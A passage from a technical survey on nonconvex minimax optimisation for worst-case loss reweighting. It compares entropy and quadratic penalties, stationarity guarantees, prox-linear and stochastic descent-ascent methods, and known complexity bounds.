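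Let s be the distance between x̂_τ and x̂. Each sum is at least (L/2)s² higher at the other sum's minimiser than at its own. Adding these two inequalities cancels the quadratic terms and shows that the value error Φ − Φ_τ is at least Ls² larger at x̂_τ than at x̂. The value error always lies between 0 and τ log n, so s is at most √(τ log n/L).

Together, x lies within ε/L + √(τ log n/L) of x̂. Since ‖∇M(x)‖ = 2L‖x − x̂‖,

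‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 2ε + 2√(Lτ log n).

Zhao compares the same two minimisers and gets a constant twice as large in the second term. The proof uses only how much the value error changes between two points, so adding a constant to Φ_τ, as the Shannon-entropy convention does, leaves the guarantee unchanged.

For the second term to be of order ε, τ must be of order ε²/(L log n). The table illustrates this for L = G = 1, n = 100 and a run that stops when ‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖ ≤ 0.1. The third column is the Lipschitz constant L + G²/τ of ∇Φ_τ.

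| τ | Largest value error | Smoothness constant | Bound on ‖∇M(x)‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 11 | 1.56 |
| 0.0022 | 0.01 | about 461 | 0.4 |

The bound in the first row is uninformative, because ‖∇M(x)‖ cannot exceed G = 1. The second row uses τ = ε²/(L log n) and gives a useful guarantee, though of 4ε rather than ε. Gradient descent on Φ_τ needs a number of steps proportional to the smoothness constant, so the second row takes about 42 times as many steps as the first. To guarantee ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 0.1, the gradient of Φ_τ must be reduced to 0.025 with τ ≈ 0.00014, which raises the smoothness constant to about 7,400.

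Published constants can be even more conservative. In Zhao's algorithm, with ordinary Euclidean distance for x, the penalty's coefficient is ε²/(512 L log n), or about 0.000004 in this example. It is this small partly because the proof must allow for subproblems being solved only approximately. In return, Zhao's stopping test is easy to run, because the algorithm stops when two successive points are within ε/(4L) of each other and never has to evaluate Φ or its envelope.

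### The square root is not an artefact

A simple example shows that τ must be this small. Suppose 99 of the 100 losses are 0 for every x and the last is x²/2, so that Φ(x) = x²/2. At τ = 0.1 and x = 0.68, the last loss is 0.23. Softmax gives it ten times the weight of any other loss, but because there are 99 others, it receives only 9 per cent of the total. The slope of Φ_τ is then 0.06, which passes a stationarity test at ε = 0.1. However, the slope of Φ is 0.68 and its envelope gradient is 0.45, both well above ε.

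The same thing happens at every temperature. At x = √(τ log n), the bad loss gets a weight of about 1/√n, so for large n the slope of Φ_τ is tiny compared with x. The envelope gradient there is (2/3)√(τ log n), which matches the second term of the bound, including the log n, up to a factor of 3. A better proof therefore could not allow a τ of larger order.

### The same arithmetic for a quadratic penalty

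The general rates from the NC-SC theory use Euclidean distances, so the simplest penalty to combine with them is (μ/2)‖y − y₀‖², where y₀ is any fixed point of Y. The largest value error is now μD²/2 in place of τ log n, and the same proof gives

‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 2ε + D√(2Lμ).

Optimisation stationarity therefore needs μ of order ε²/(LD²), which makes κ = L/μ of order (LD/ε)².

Game stationarity allows a much larger penalty than optimisation stationarity. The penalty does not affect the x-gradient, and it changes the y-gradient by μ‖y − y₀‖, which is at most μD. A pair that is ε-game-stationary for the regularised problem therefore has a residual of at most ε + μD in the original one. Taking μ = ε/D is enough, which gives κ = LD/ε. With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 100 for game stationarity and 10,000 for optimisation stationarity.

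Substituting these values into the NC-SC bounds gives the following costs for the original problem.

| NC-SC bound | Game stationarity, κ = LD/ε | Optimisation stationarity, κ = (LD/ε)² |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients: √κ LΔ/ε² | L^(3/2)D^(1/2)Δ/ε^(5/2) | L²DΔ/ε³ |
| Stochastic gradients: κLΔσ²/ε⁴ | L²DΔσ²/ε⁵ | L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶ |
| Mean-square smooth oracle: κ^(3/2)LΔσ/ε³ | L^(5/2)D^(3/2)Δσ/ε^(9/2) | L⁴D³Δσ/ε⁶ |

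The penalty also changes the initial gap by at most μD²/2. For optimisation stationarity, this change is of order ε²/L, which is small compared with Δ when ε ≪ √(LΔ). For game stationarity, it is of order εD, which is small compared with Δ when ε ≪ Δ/D. The NC-C lower bounds require the same conditions.

The two exact-gradient entries are the optimal NC-C rates, constants included, and so is the stochastic entry for optimisation stationarity. In these cases, no method can do better than regularising and then running the best NC-SC method. The exact-gradient lower bounds of Pan and colleagues also apply to deterministic methods that add their own penalty. In the last row, variance reduction changes the complexity of reaching optimisation stationarity by a factor of LD/σ, which doesn't depend on ε.

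In the stochastic case, *SAPD+* (Zhang, Aybat and Gürbüzbalaban, 2022) proves a guarantee of order Lκ/ε⁴ with strong concavity and L³/ε⁶ without it. Substituting κ = (LD/ε)² into the first gives the second, with an extra factor of D². The strongly concave result allows an unbounded Y, but the merely concave result needs Y to be bounded. This is consistent with the substitution, because without a finite D no positive μ would keep the value error small.

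The bound this substitution gives depends on the NC-SC method it starts from. The stochastic two-timescale guarantee of Lin and colleagues, κ³/ε⁴, becomes ε⁻¹⁰ for optimisation stationarity. Their direct analysis of the same algorithm without any penalty gives ε⁻⁸, so here the penalty worsens the proven bound.

The Euclidean rates don't apply directly to the KL penalty, since the natural distance between weight vectors is the 1-norm. Zhao's framework allows a different norm for each player. If the regularised inner problem can be solved to any accuracy, as it can with the softmax formula, Zhao's method needs on the order of ε⁻³ gradients in x, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is the same as for the quadratic penalty.

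### What the penalty does for single-loop methods

The optimal methods are more complicated than descent ascent. *Smoothing Meets Perturbation* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares a quadratic penalty with smoothing in simple methods that update each variable once per iteration. With smoothing, the model x descends on f(x,y) + (r/2)‖x − z‖², where r > 3L and z is an added sequence that moves a small fraction β of the way towards x at each iteration. The table gives the number of iterations as a power of ε.

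| Method | Game stationarity | Optimisation stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale descent ascent | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |
| With the quadratic penalty | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ |
| With smoothing | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ |
| With both | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ |

Li and colleagues proved that every entry for the last three methods is tight for the step sizes they use. The penalty alone speeds up convergence to game stationarity but leaves the exponent for optimisation stationarity unchanged. At ε = 0.01, with every other quantity set to 1 and constants ignored, descent ascent with the penalty takes 10⁸ iterations to reach game stationarity and 10¹² to reach optimisation stationarity.

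The iteration counts in the table follow from the step sizes. With the penalty alone, the model's step is again smaller than the opponent's by a factor of order κ². The model's step is therefore of order μ²/L³, and the method takes on the order of κ²LΔ/ε² iterations. Setting κ to LD/ε gives L³D²Δ/ε⁴ iterations for game stationarity, and setting it to (LD/ε)² gives L⁵D⁴Δ/ε⁶ for optimisation stationarity.

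With smoothing, both players can take steps of order 1/L, and only z has to move slowly. β is of order ε²/(LD)² without a penalty and μ/L with one. For game stationarity, μ/L is ε/(LD), which is larger than ε²/(LD)² by a factor of LD/ε, so the penalty saves one power of ε. For optimisation stationarity, μ/L equals ε²/(LD)², so z moves no faster than it would without the penalty.

The ε⁻⁶ lower bound reflects the step-size rule more than the use of penalties. Li and colleagues prove it with a function f(x,y) = h(x)y, where h is a multiple of x² near zero and y lies in [0, D]. The run starts with y = D and, when D is around 1, x of order ε/L. Ordinary gradient descent with a step of order 1/L would halve x in a few iterations, but the rule prescribes a step for x of order ε⁴/(L⁵D⁴), so halving x takes on the order of (LD/ε)⁴ iterations. Tuning the step for x by hand would work far better on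 this function.

Li and colleagues also give a method that uses an inner loop and comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rates. It takes on the order of LΔ/ε² outer steps, each using about √κ gradients, which gives the √κ LΔ/ε² in the earlier table.

### A trap on the simplex

The argument for game stationarity relies on the penalty changing the opponent's gradient by at most μD. This bound fails for the KL penalty because the entropy's gradient grows without limit as a weight approaches zero. Softmax weights can therefore be nearly optimal replies and still fail the game-stationarity test by a wide margin.

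With two losses, 1 and 0, and τ = 0.1, the softmax weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the weighted loss is only 0.00005 below the largest loss. The opponent's gradient in the original game is the vector of losses, (1, 0). The weights must sum to 1, so only the differences between losses matter, and subtracting the mean leaves (0.5, −0.5). Both weights are positive, so the opponent can move in that direction, and the residual is the full length of this vector, 0.71.

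Lowering the temperature τ does not reduce the residual. Softmax weights are always positive in exact arithmetic, so the residual always equals the length of the loss vector after subtracting its mean. At the corner (1, 0), only 0.00006 away from the softmax weights, the residual is exactly zero because any further movement towards the first loss would leave the simplex.

The residual measures how fast the opponent could gain by moving, but not how far there is to go. Here the opponent could gain at a rate of 0.71 per unit of distance, over a distance of 0.00006, and the product is the missing 0.00005. The earlier conversion from game to optimisation stationarity replaces this gap in value by the residual times the whole diameter D. Keeping the gap itself gives a better bound. For any weights q with ‖Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x)‖ ≤ ε,

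‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 2ε + 2√(L·gap), where gap = max_i ℓ_i(x) − Σ q_i ℓ_i(x).

With L = 1, the second term is 0.013 for the two losses above. In the bound that uses the residual, that term is 2, so the bound is useless whenever G is below 2. The gap is also easy to compute, since it requires only the n losses at x.

To get a game-stationary pair, one can drop every weight smaller than θ times the largest and rescale the rest. The remaining losses differ by at most τ log(1/θ). If k losses remain, the opponent's residual is at most (√k/2)·τ log(1/θ), and the model's gradient changes by at most 2Gnθ. For losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 0.1, dropping the third weight cuts the residual from 0.59 to 0.14. The residual bound depends on θ only through a logarithm, so a τ roughly proportional to ε is enough, as with the quadratic penalty, though the factor √k requires a smaller τ when many losses remain.

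### A fixed temperature or a vanishing one

If τ stays fixed while ε shrinks, the regularised problem keeps its NC-SC rate. Making ‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖ ten times smaller takes 100 times as many exact gradients or 10,000 times as many stochastic ones. For the same tenfold improvement in optimisation stationarity of Φ, the optimal gradient counts rise by factors of 1,000 and 1,000,000.

The faster rate applies to Φ_τ. With n = 100, L = 1 and τ = 0.1, reducing ‖∇Φ_τ(x)‖ to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many exact gradients as reducing it to 0.1, but lowers the guarantee for Φ only from 1.56 to 1.36. Once ε is well below √(Lτ log n), further optimisation at the same temperature barely improves the guarantee for Φ.

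Choosing τ from an acceptable value error is also misleading, because the bound on ‖∇M(x)‖ contains a term proportional to the square root of that error. When L = 1, a value error of at most 0.01 leaves a term of 2√0.01 = 0.2 in the bound. Reducing that term to 0.02 requires a value error of at most 0.0001.

Lowering the temperature during the run is a compromise that has not so far produced a better rate. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods* cites an earlier method, FORMDA, that shrinks its dual penalty during the run and has a bound of about ε^(−13/2) iterations for game stationarity. The paper's method keeps the penalty constant and needs ε⁻⁵ stochastic gradients.

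A fixed temperature is sound when Φ_τ is the objective the user wants, for instance because the losses are noisy and the weights should not swing whenever the losses change order. The size of ∇Φ_τ(x) is then the right quantity to report. If the target is the largest loss, the gap at the final x can be used to check whether τ was small enough. This gap depends only on the losses at that x, whereas the worst-case term τ log n covers every possible set of losses. The gap is zero when all the losses are equal. When one loss exceeds all the others by at least 2τ log n, the gap is at most about 2τ log n/n, or 0.009 for n = 100 and τ = 0.1. It is large when many losses lie below the largest by roughly τ log n or less, as with the 99 zero losses above, where it is 0.21. In that case a lower temperature is needed, because further steps at the old one would not help.

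## Do the general lower bounds apply when the adversary only weights a finite list of losses?

The general lower bounds do not apply when the adversary weights a short list of losses whose values can be computed exactly. The ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁶ bounds rely on functions for which the adversary's best reply takes many queries to find. In reweighting, one evaluation of the n losses shows which is the largest, and methods that use this fact reach a nearly stationary point of Φ in on the order of ε⁻² steps. Noise in the losses restores part of the difficulty.

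### The hard functions are not reweighting problems

In reweighting, the gradient in q is the list of losses, which does not depend on q. In the hard function of Wu and colleagues, the gradient in one dual coordinate depends on its neighbours, so an algorithm must move along the dual path one coordinate at a time. No choice of losses can create such a path in q, because information can pass from one weight to another only through x.

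The best replies also differ, since in that construction they always lie inside the opponent's ball, whereas in reweighting some corner of the simplex is always a best reply. Song and Xu also use a dual path, and Zhang and colleagues use a quadratic lifting that is curved in y, so neither construction covers a linear inner problem.

One can turn any concave inner problem into a list by choosing many points y_j in Y and treating f(x,y_j) as the j-th loss. But the hard function for ε = 0.01 has about 10⁴ stages, each with its own best reply, so even two candidate replies per stage give about 2^(10⁴) combinations to list. The general bounds may hold for lists that long, but they don't imply a lower bound for ten tasks.

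Some bounds do carry over. If all n losses are copies of one function that is hard to minimise, the weights have no effect and the bounds for ordinary minimisation apply. Bounds on particular algorithms can also carry over. For example, descent ascent with a quadratic penalty can need ε⁻⁶ iterations at its prescribed step sizes on the function h(x)y with y between 0 and D. This is a reweighting problem with the two losses 0 and D·h(x), so the algorithm can be that slow even with only two losses.

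### The prox-linear method

The maximum is a simple, known function, and only the losses inside it are expensive. The prox-linear method, which Drusvyatskiy and Paquette (2016), in *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps*, analyse for any convex Lipschitz outer function, keeps the maximum and replaces each loss by its tangent plane at the current x. The next point x⁺ minimises, over z,

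max_i [ℓ_i(x) + ⟨∇ℓ_i(x), z − x⟩] + (L/2)‖z − x‖².

This problem is convex even when the losses are not. Each loss lies within (L/2)‖z − x‖² of its tangent plane, so the expression is never below Φ(z), and at z = x it equals Φ(x). It is also L-strongly convex, so its minimum is at least (L/2)‖x⁺ − x‖² below its value at x. Hence

Φ(x⁺) ≤ Φ(x) − (L/2)‖x⁺ − x‖².

Let p = L(x − x⁺) be the prox-gradient. Each step with ‖p‖ > ε lowers Φ by more than ε²/(2L), and Φ can fall by at most Δ in total, so the method reaches ‖p‖ ≤ ε within about 2LΔ/ε² steps. Drusvyatskiy and Paquette prove that ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 4‖p‖, so ‖p‖ ≤ ε/4 is enough for optimisation stationarity at ε, which therefore takes at most about 32LΔ/ε² steps.

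The slope of Φ itself need not shrink. In their example, Φ is |x² − 1|, the larger of the losses x² − 1 and 1 − x². Starting at 1.1, the method moves to 1.0045 and then to 1.00001. The prox-gradient falls from 0.19 to 0.009, while the slope of Φ stays close to 2.

To solve the subproblem, one can swap the minimum over z and the maximum over q, because it is convex in z and linear in q. The model's best reply to weights q is the step −(1/L) Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x), and substituting this leaves

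max over q of Σ q_i ℓ_i(x) − (1/(2L))‖Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x)‖².

So each step is a small reweighting problem in which the adversary is penalised for making the combined gradient large. Solving it requires only the n losses and the n × n table of inner products between their gradients. For the losses x and −x at x = 0.01, with L = 1, the weights are 0.505 and 0.495, and the step moves x exactly to zero. Descent ascent with equal step sizes cycles on this problem.

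Each step uses n loss gradients. In the oracle model of the lower bounds, these are n queries at the same x, one at each corner of the simplex, so the total number of queries is of order nLΔ/ε². When n is well below LD/ε, this is fewer than the L²DΔ/ε³ queries that the general bound requires, so that bound cannot cover reweighting.

In 2022 Li and colleagues wrote that the lowest complexity for a maximum of finitely many functions was an open question. The copies argument determines the power of ε for exact gradients, but it gives no factor of n, so the best dependence on n remains unclear. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes a related result by Yudin and Gasnikov, who prove matching lower bounds for methods with access to every component function and its gradient. Their outer function is a norm instead of a maximum.

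The main practical obstacle is memory, since the method keeps n gradients, each as large as the model. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing the gradients takes 40 gigabytes for ten tasks and 400 terabytes for 100,000 examples. Drusvyatskiy and Paquette also analyse a version that never stores the gradients. It smooths the outer function and solves each subproblem with a fast gradient method that needs only products of the gradient matrix with vectors. This version needs on the order of ε⁻³ such products, up to logarithmic factors.

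### What smoothing costs when the losses are exact

Gradient descent on Φ_τ needs only one weighted gradient per step. With τ of order ε²/(L log n), as optimisation stationarity requires, the curvature G²/τ is of order LG² log n/ε². The number of steps is this curvature times Δ/ε², or LG²Δ log n/ε⁴.

A proximal-point loop does better. It repeatedly replaces x by x̂, the minimiser of Φ(z) + L‖z − x‖². This sum is no larger at x̂ than at x, so each replacement lowers Φ by at least L‖x − x̂‖² = ‖∇M(x)‖²/(4L), and about 4LΔ/ε² replacements are enough to reach ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε. Each inner problem is L-strongly convex. If Φ_τ replaces Φ, the gradient of the inner objective has a Lipschitz constant of order G²/τ, and an accelerated gradient method solves the problem in about √(G²/(τL)) = G√(log n)/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The total is of order LGΔ√(log n)/ε³ steps, up to the same factor.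 Thekumparampil and colleagues prove a rate of this order for the maximum of finitely many nonconvex functions, and *An accelerated inexact proximal point method for solving nonconvex-concave min-max problems* (2019) lists the same problem among its applications.

One can also skip the smoothing and step along the gradient of the largest loss. This subgradient method takes on the order of LG²Δ/ε⁴ steps, each using n loss values but only one loss gradient. Li and Pan (2026), in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization*, prove that no algorithm, randomised or not, can improve on this order in general if its oracle returns only Φ(x) and the subgradients of Φ at x. Where a single loss is the largest, such an oracle reveals nothing about the others. The hard function in their proof takes maxima over about G²/ε² linear pieces at a time. The prox-linear count nLΔ/ε² also equals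 LG²Δ/ε⁴ when n = G²/ε², so seeing every loss stops being an advantage at about that list length, which is 10,000 for G = 1 and ε = 0.01.

The last column of the table gives the total number of loss gradients for n = 10 and ε = 0.01, with every other quantity set to 1 and constants and logarithms ignored.

| Method | Steps | Loss gradients per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient steps on Φ | LG²Δ/ε⁴ | 1 | 10⁸ |
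| Gradient descent on Φ_τ | LG²Δ log n/ε⁴ | n | 10⁹ |
| Proximal point with accelerated smoothing | LGΔ√(log n)/ε³ | n | 10⁷ |
| Prox-linear | LΔ/ε² | n | 10⁵ |

Gradient descent on Φ_τ comes last, although the count is pessimistic because it assumes the greatest possible curvature, G²/τ, everywhere.

A single-loop method can also benefit from the finite list. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) proves that smoothed descent ascent reaches a stationary pair in O(ε⁻²) iterations for a maximum of finitely many functions, compared with ε⁻⁴ for general NC-C problems. The theorem shows that suitable step-size constants exist and do not depend on ε, but it gives no bound on how small they are, so the factor multiplying ε⁻² may be very large on a particular problem.

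### Noisy losses

Now suppose that each ℓ_i is an average over a data distribution and the algorithm sees only samples. The gradient with respect to the adversary's weights is the vector of losses, so σ² also bounds the variance of the sampled losses. An average of m samples has variance σ²/m, so it takes about σ²/δ² samples to tell apart two losses that differ by δ.

The bound ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ 2ε + 2√(L·gap) from the previous section allows a gap in value of order ε²/L, so δ must be of that order. Comparing losses at a single x then takes on the order of σ²L²/ε⁴ samples, while estimating a loss gradient to within ε takes only σ²/ε².

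A small example shows that the comparison can be unavoidable. Let the two losses be linear in a single parameter x, 2εx and −2εx + s, where s is either 4ε²/L or −4ε²/L. Their maximum is smallest where they cross, at x = ε/L in one case and x = −ε/L in the other, and ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε holds only within ε/(2L) of the crossing. No x works for both cases, so the algorithm has to find the sign of s. Exact gradients don't help, because they don't depend on s. With σ = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two values of s differ by 0.0008, so σ²/δ² is about 1.6 million.

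If a prox-linear method made such a comparison at each of its ε⁻² steps, it would need ε⁻⁶ loss values and ε⁻⁴ loss gradients. *Stochastic Composition Optimization of Functions without Lipschitz Continuous Gradient* (2022) proves these counts for a minibatch prox-linear method, but it assumes a differentiable outer function, which excludes the maximum. Papers in this line of work usually use ε to bound the squared norm of the prox-gradient, so their exponents are half those given here.

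Variance reduction lowers both counts. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Prox-Linear Algorithms for Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Zhang and Xiao, 2020) gives a method that works for any convex outer function and needs ε⁻⁵ loss values and ε⁻³ gradients.

A rough calculation explains the first exponent. Successive points are about ε/L apart, so a sampled loss changes by at most about Gε/L between them. Using G²/ε³ samples per step, an algorithm can add up these changes for 1/ε steps before the error in its running estimate reaches ε²/L. A fresh estimate every 1/ε steps takes ε⁻⁴ samples, which adds another ε⁻³ per step. Over ε⁻² steps, the total is ε⁻⁵ samples.

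This is fewer than the ε⁻⁶ queries that Song and Xu prove necessary for general NC-C problems with a mean-square smooth oracle. The calculation relies on sampled losses changing little between nearby points, which mean-square smoothness implies in reweighting. Reweighting a short list is therefore easier than the general problem even with noise. But the method evaluates all n losses at every step, so the advantage disappears once n is around 1/ε.

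If the data are N fixed examples, Zhang and Xiao's count becomes N + N^(4/5)/ε². For a million examples, the second term is about 16 times smaller than the N/ε² needed for exact evaluation at every step. Wu and Grimmer (2024), in *Some Unified Theory for Variance Reduced Prox-Linear Methods*, prove a count of the same order that holds with high probability, while the earlier guarantee held only on average over runs. They also replace a constant that can grow like √n, where n is the number of losses.

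### Sampling from a long list

When n is large, an algorithm should not have to touch every loss at every step. One way to avoid this is to write the maximum as a sum:

max_i ℓ_i(x) = min over s of s + Σ max(ℓ_i(x) − s, 0).

The minimum occurs when s lies between the largest and second-largest losses, where only one term of the sum is positive. Each term involves a single loss, so an algorithm can sample a few terms and keep running estimates of the other losses. Minimising a sum in which each term applies an outer function to its own expected value is called finite-sum coupled compositional optimisation.

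For outer functions with kinks, *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2023) gave a method with a rate of ε⁻⁶. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to ε⁻⁵ with SONEX, a single-loop method that rounds off each kink over a width of order ε. The slope there then changes at a rate of about 1/ε, so the loss estimates must be accurate to about ε². SONEX gives each new sample a weight of order ε⁴ in the running estimate, which amounts to averaging over about ε⁻⁴ samples, the same number that a single comparison needs.

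The ε⁻⁵ rate holds for a weaker kind of stationarity, in which the slopes of the outer functions may be evaluated at loss values that are off by ε. To get a point near a stationary one, Chen and colleagues assume that the gradients of the inner functions are linearly independent, by a margin that doesn't shrink with ε. The losses themselves can never satisfy this assumption as inner functions, because some weighted sum of their gradients is zero at a stationary point of Φ.

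The sum above may still satisfy the independence condition. Its inner functions are ℓ_i(x) − s, so each gradient has an extra entry of −1 for s. For the losses x and −x, the gradients become (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which are orthogonal. Two losses with identical gradients would still violate the condition. The sum is also a penalty form of minimising s subject to ℓ_i(x) ≤ s for every i. Chen and colleagues prove an ε⁻⁵ rate for constrained problems too, and note that analyses of such problems commonly assume this kind of independence.

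Much of the extra complexity comes from kinks in the outer functions. When the outer functions are smooth, *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* (2026) gives rates of nε⁻⁴, and nε⁻³ under mean-square smoothness, with the same powers of ε as in ordinary minimisation.

*Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (2026) allows a kinked outer function and proves a gap of order K^(−1/4) after K iterations, so the gap falls below ε in about ε⁻⁴ iterations. The gap measures how far the linearised objective could fall within the domain, and it is at least ‖p‖²/L. Guaranteeing ‖p‖ ≤ ε this way therefore requires a gap of order ε²/L, which takes about ε⁻⁸ iterations.

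The published lower bounds specific to this class seem to cover only convex losses. Wang and Yang (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithm for Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, prove lower bounds that nearly match their algorithm's upper bound, and worst-group training is one application. The ε⁻⁴ guarantee of Luo and colleagues for softmax weights also assumes convex losses, and it bounds the gap to the optimal value rather than the gradient norm.

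For nonconvex losses, the copies argument gives a lower bound of order ε⁻³ gradient samples under mean-square smoothness, and the variance-reduced prox-linear method matches its dependence on ε. The two-line example gives a lower bound of order ε⁻⁴ samples of loss values, but the best known method needs order ε⁻⁵. A longer chain of such comparisons might raise this lower bound to ε⁻⁵, but nobody seems to have constructed one.

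## Which stochastic methods keep the weights as variables, and what do they guarantee?

The simplest stochastic method stores the weights q next to the model and updates both from the same batch of samples. It is two-timescale descent ascent with estimates in place of exact gradients:

```
set q_i = 1/n for every i
repeat T times:
    draw M samples
    g ← estimate of Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i(x)
    v ← estimate of the losses (ℓ_1(x), …, ℓ_n(x)),
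        minus the gradient of the penalty at q
    x ← x − η_x g
    q ← the point of the simplex nearest to q + η_q v
return x from a step drawn uniformly at random
```

Both estimates use the old pair (x, q). The output is drawn at random from the steps of the run because the proof bounds the average of ‖∇Φ(x)‖² over the run, and this average is the expected value of ‖∇Φ(x)‖² at a randomly drawn step.

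### Step sizes and batch sizes

When the objective is smooth and μ-strongly concave in the weights, Lin and colleagues use step sizes η_x = 1/(16(κ+1)²L) and η_q = 1/L, with batch size M = max{1, 48κσ²/ε²}. The method uses on the order of κ³ε⁻⁴ stochastic gradients in total. For κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each step uses 4.8 million samples.

The batch is this large because the opponent's step is long. A step of length 1/L adds noise of mean square σ²/(ML²) to the weights and removes about 1/κ of their squared distance to the best reply, so that distance settles near κσ²/(ML²). The squared error in the model's gradient is at most L² times this, or about κσ²/M, and it must stay below a fraction of ε².

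With a batch size of M = 1, shorter steps for the opponent average the noise over time, and the model's steps then shrink in proportion. This alone would keep the total number of gradient evaluations at κ³ε⁻⁴, but Lin and colleagues can prove only κ³ε⁻⁵, probably because noise in the model's steps also moves the best reply. These random movements may not cancel if the best reply is only Lipschitz in x. In entropic reweighting, the best reply is a set of softmax weights, which are smooth in x, so the movements should largely cancel.

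Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, avoid large batches in another way. Their model moves a fixed distance η_x at every step, along a running average of past gradients, so a noisy gradient cannot move the best reply by more than κη_x. They prove a rate of ε⁻⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, with a constant batch size. The guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average, but it assumes that the noise in the x-gradient has a fixed upper bound.

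If the objective is only concave in the weights, Lin and colleagues prove a complexity of order ε⁻⁸ using one sample per step. The step size is of order ε² for the weights and ε⁶ for the model. For L = G = σ = 1, D = √2 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give η_q ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ and η_x ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. In double precision, a change as small as η_x to a parameter near 1 rounds away. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues tuned the ratio of the two step sizes over 10, 100 and 1,000 and the batch size over 10, 100 and 200.

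### Why these theorems exclude the KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the i-th entry of the q-gradient is

ℓ_i(x) − τ log(n q_i) − τ,

which tends to infinity as q_i goes to zero. The curvature τ/q_i grows faster still. No finite L bounds it on the closed simplex, so the step 1/L and the condition number κ have no meaning there. The problem also shows up in code. Projection onto the simplex often sets a weight to exactly zero, and the next gradient then contains the logarithm of zero.

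Theorems with weaker smoothness assumptions don't cover the KL penalty either. Lin and colleagues' second pair of theorems allows nonsmooth objectives but requires bounded slopes, and the slope of the KL penalty is unbounded. Gao and Liu allow the curvature to grow in proportion to the size of the gradient, but the KL penalty's curvature grows faster. Near the boundary, its gradient grows like τ log(1/q_i), while its curvature is τ/q_i. At q_i = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1, the gradient is about 14 and the curvature is a million.

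### A floor under the weights, or a quadratic penalty

One remedy is to require q_i ≥ δ for every i. The opponent's best reply is then the softmax with the smallest weights raised to δ and the others scaled down so that the weights still sum to 1. It differs from the softmax weights by at most 2nδ in the 1-norm, so the gradient of the regularised worst case changes by at most 2nδG. For n = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00025 keeps this error to at most ε/2.

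Such a floor makes the bound in the smooth theorem large. The greatest curvature is about τ/δ and the least is 2τ, so κ is of order 1/(2δ), or 2,000 here, and the bound contains κ³. The bound in the nonsmooth theorem depends on slopes instead, and the floor limits the penalty's slope to roughly τ log(1/(nδ)), which is 0.6 at τ = 0.1. In this setting Lin and colleagues prove a rate of ε⁻⁶, up to logarithms, using one sample per step. The opponent's step size falls as 1/(μt) within each block of steps and resets at the start of the next. Lowering the floor further barely increases this bound, but the rate is worse than ε⁻⁴.

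A quadratic penalty (μ/2)‖q − uniform‖² is smooth on the whole simplex, so the standard theorems apply to it whenever the losses have bounded, Lipschitz gradients. Its disadvantage is the extra curvature when many losses move together. Lin and colleagues use it in their reweighting experiments, and so do Zhang and colleagues in their tests of SAPD+. Both multiply each loss by 1/n and choose a strength for which the best weights are

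q_i = (1 + ℓ_i − average loss)/n

wherever this is positive. An example whose loss is 1 above the average gets only twice the ordinary weight, so these experiments are much closer to average-case than to worst-case training.

### The multiplicative update

The remedy that suits the KL penalty best is to change how the ascent step measures distance. Projected ascent maximises the linear approximation of the objective minus a squared distance from the old weights. Mirror ascent subtracts KL(q‖q_old)/η instead. Its solution is

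q_i ← q_i^(1−ητ) exp(ηℓ_i(x)), normalised to sum to 1.

The weights stay positive without any projection. The effect is easiest to see in the logarithms. Let p be the softmax weights at the current x, so that ℓ_i/τ = log p_i plus a constant. Taking logs of the update gives

log(q_i^new/p_i) = (1 − ητ) log(q_i/p_i) + c,

where c is the same for every i. The error in the log-ratio of any two weights therefore shrinks by exactly 1 − ητ at each step. If ητ = 1, a single step gives the softmax weights, whatever the old weights were.

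For losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 0.1, the softmax weights are 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0003. Ten multiplicative steps from equal weights, with ητ = 0.2, give 0.856, 0.144 and 0.0007. Near the same solution, projected ascent needs about 1,100 steps to reduce the error tenfold, because the curvature is about 475 times as large in the direction of the smallest weight as it is between the two largest.

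The definition in *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2022) accounts for the difference. It measures strong convexity against a Bregman distance, the gap between a convex function and its tangent plane. For the entropy, that distance is the KL divergence. The KL penalty exceeds its tangent plane at q by exactly τ·KL(q′‖q), so its greatest and least curvature by this measure are both τ, and its condition number is 1.

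The update also has a simple reading as an average. The stored weights are always the softmax of a running average s_i of past losses, with

s_i ← (1 − ητ)s_i + ητ ℓ_i(x).

The tracking argument for strongly concave problems carries over with e, the largest error |s_i − ℓ_i(x)|, in place of the distance to the best reply. An error of e in the losses changes the model's gradient by at most (G/τ)e, and a model step changes each loss by at most G times its length. Hence

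e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ + η_xG²/τ) e_t + η_xG‖∇Φ_τ(x_t)‖.

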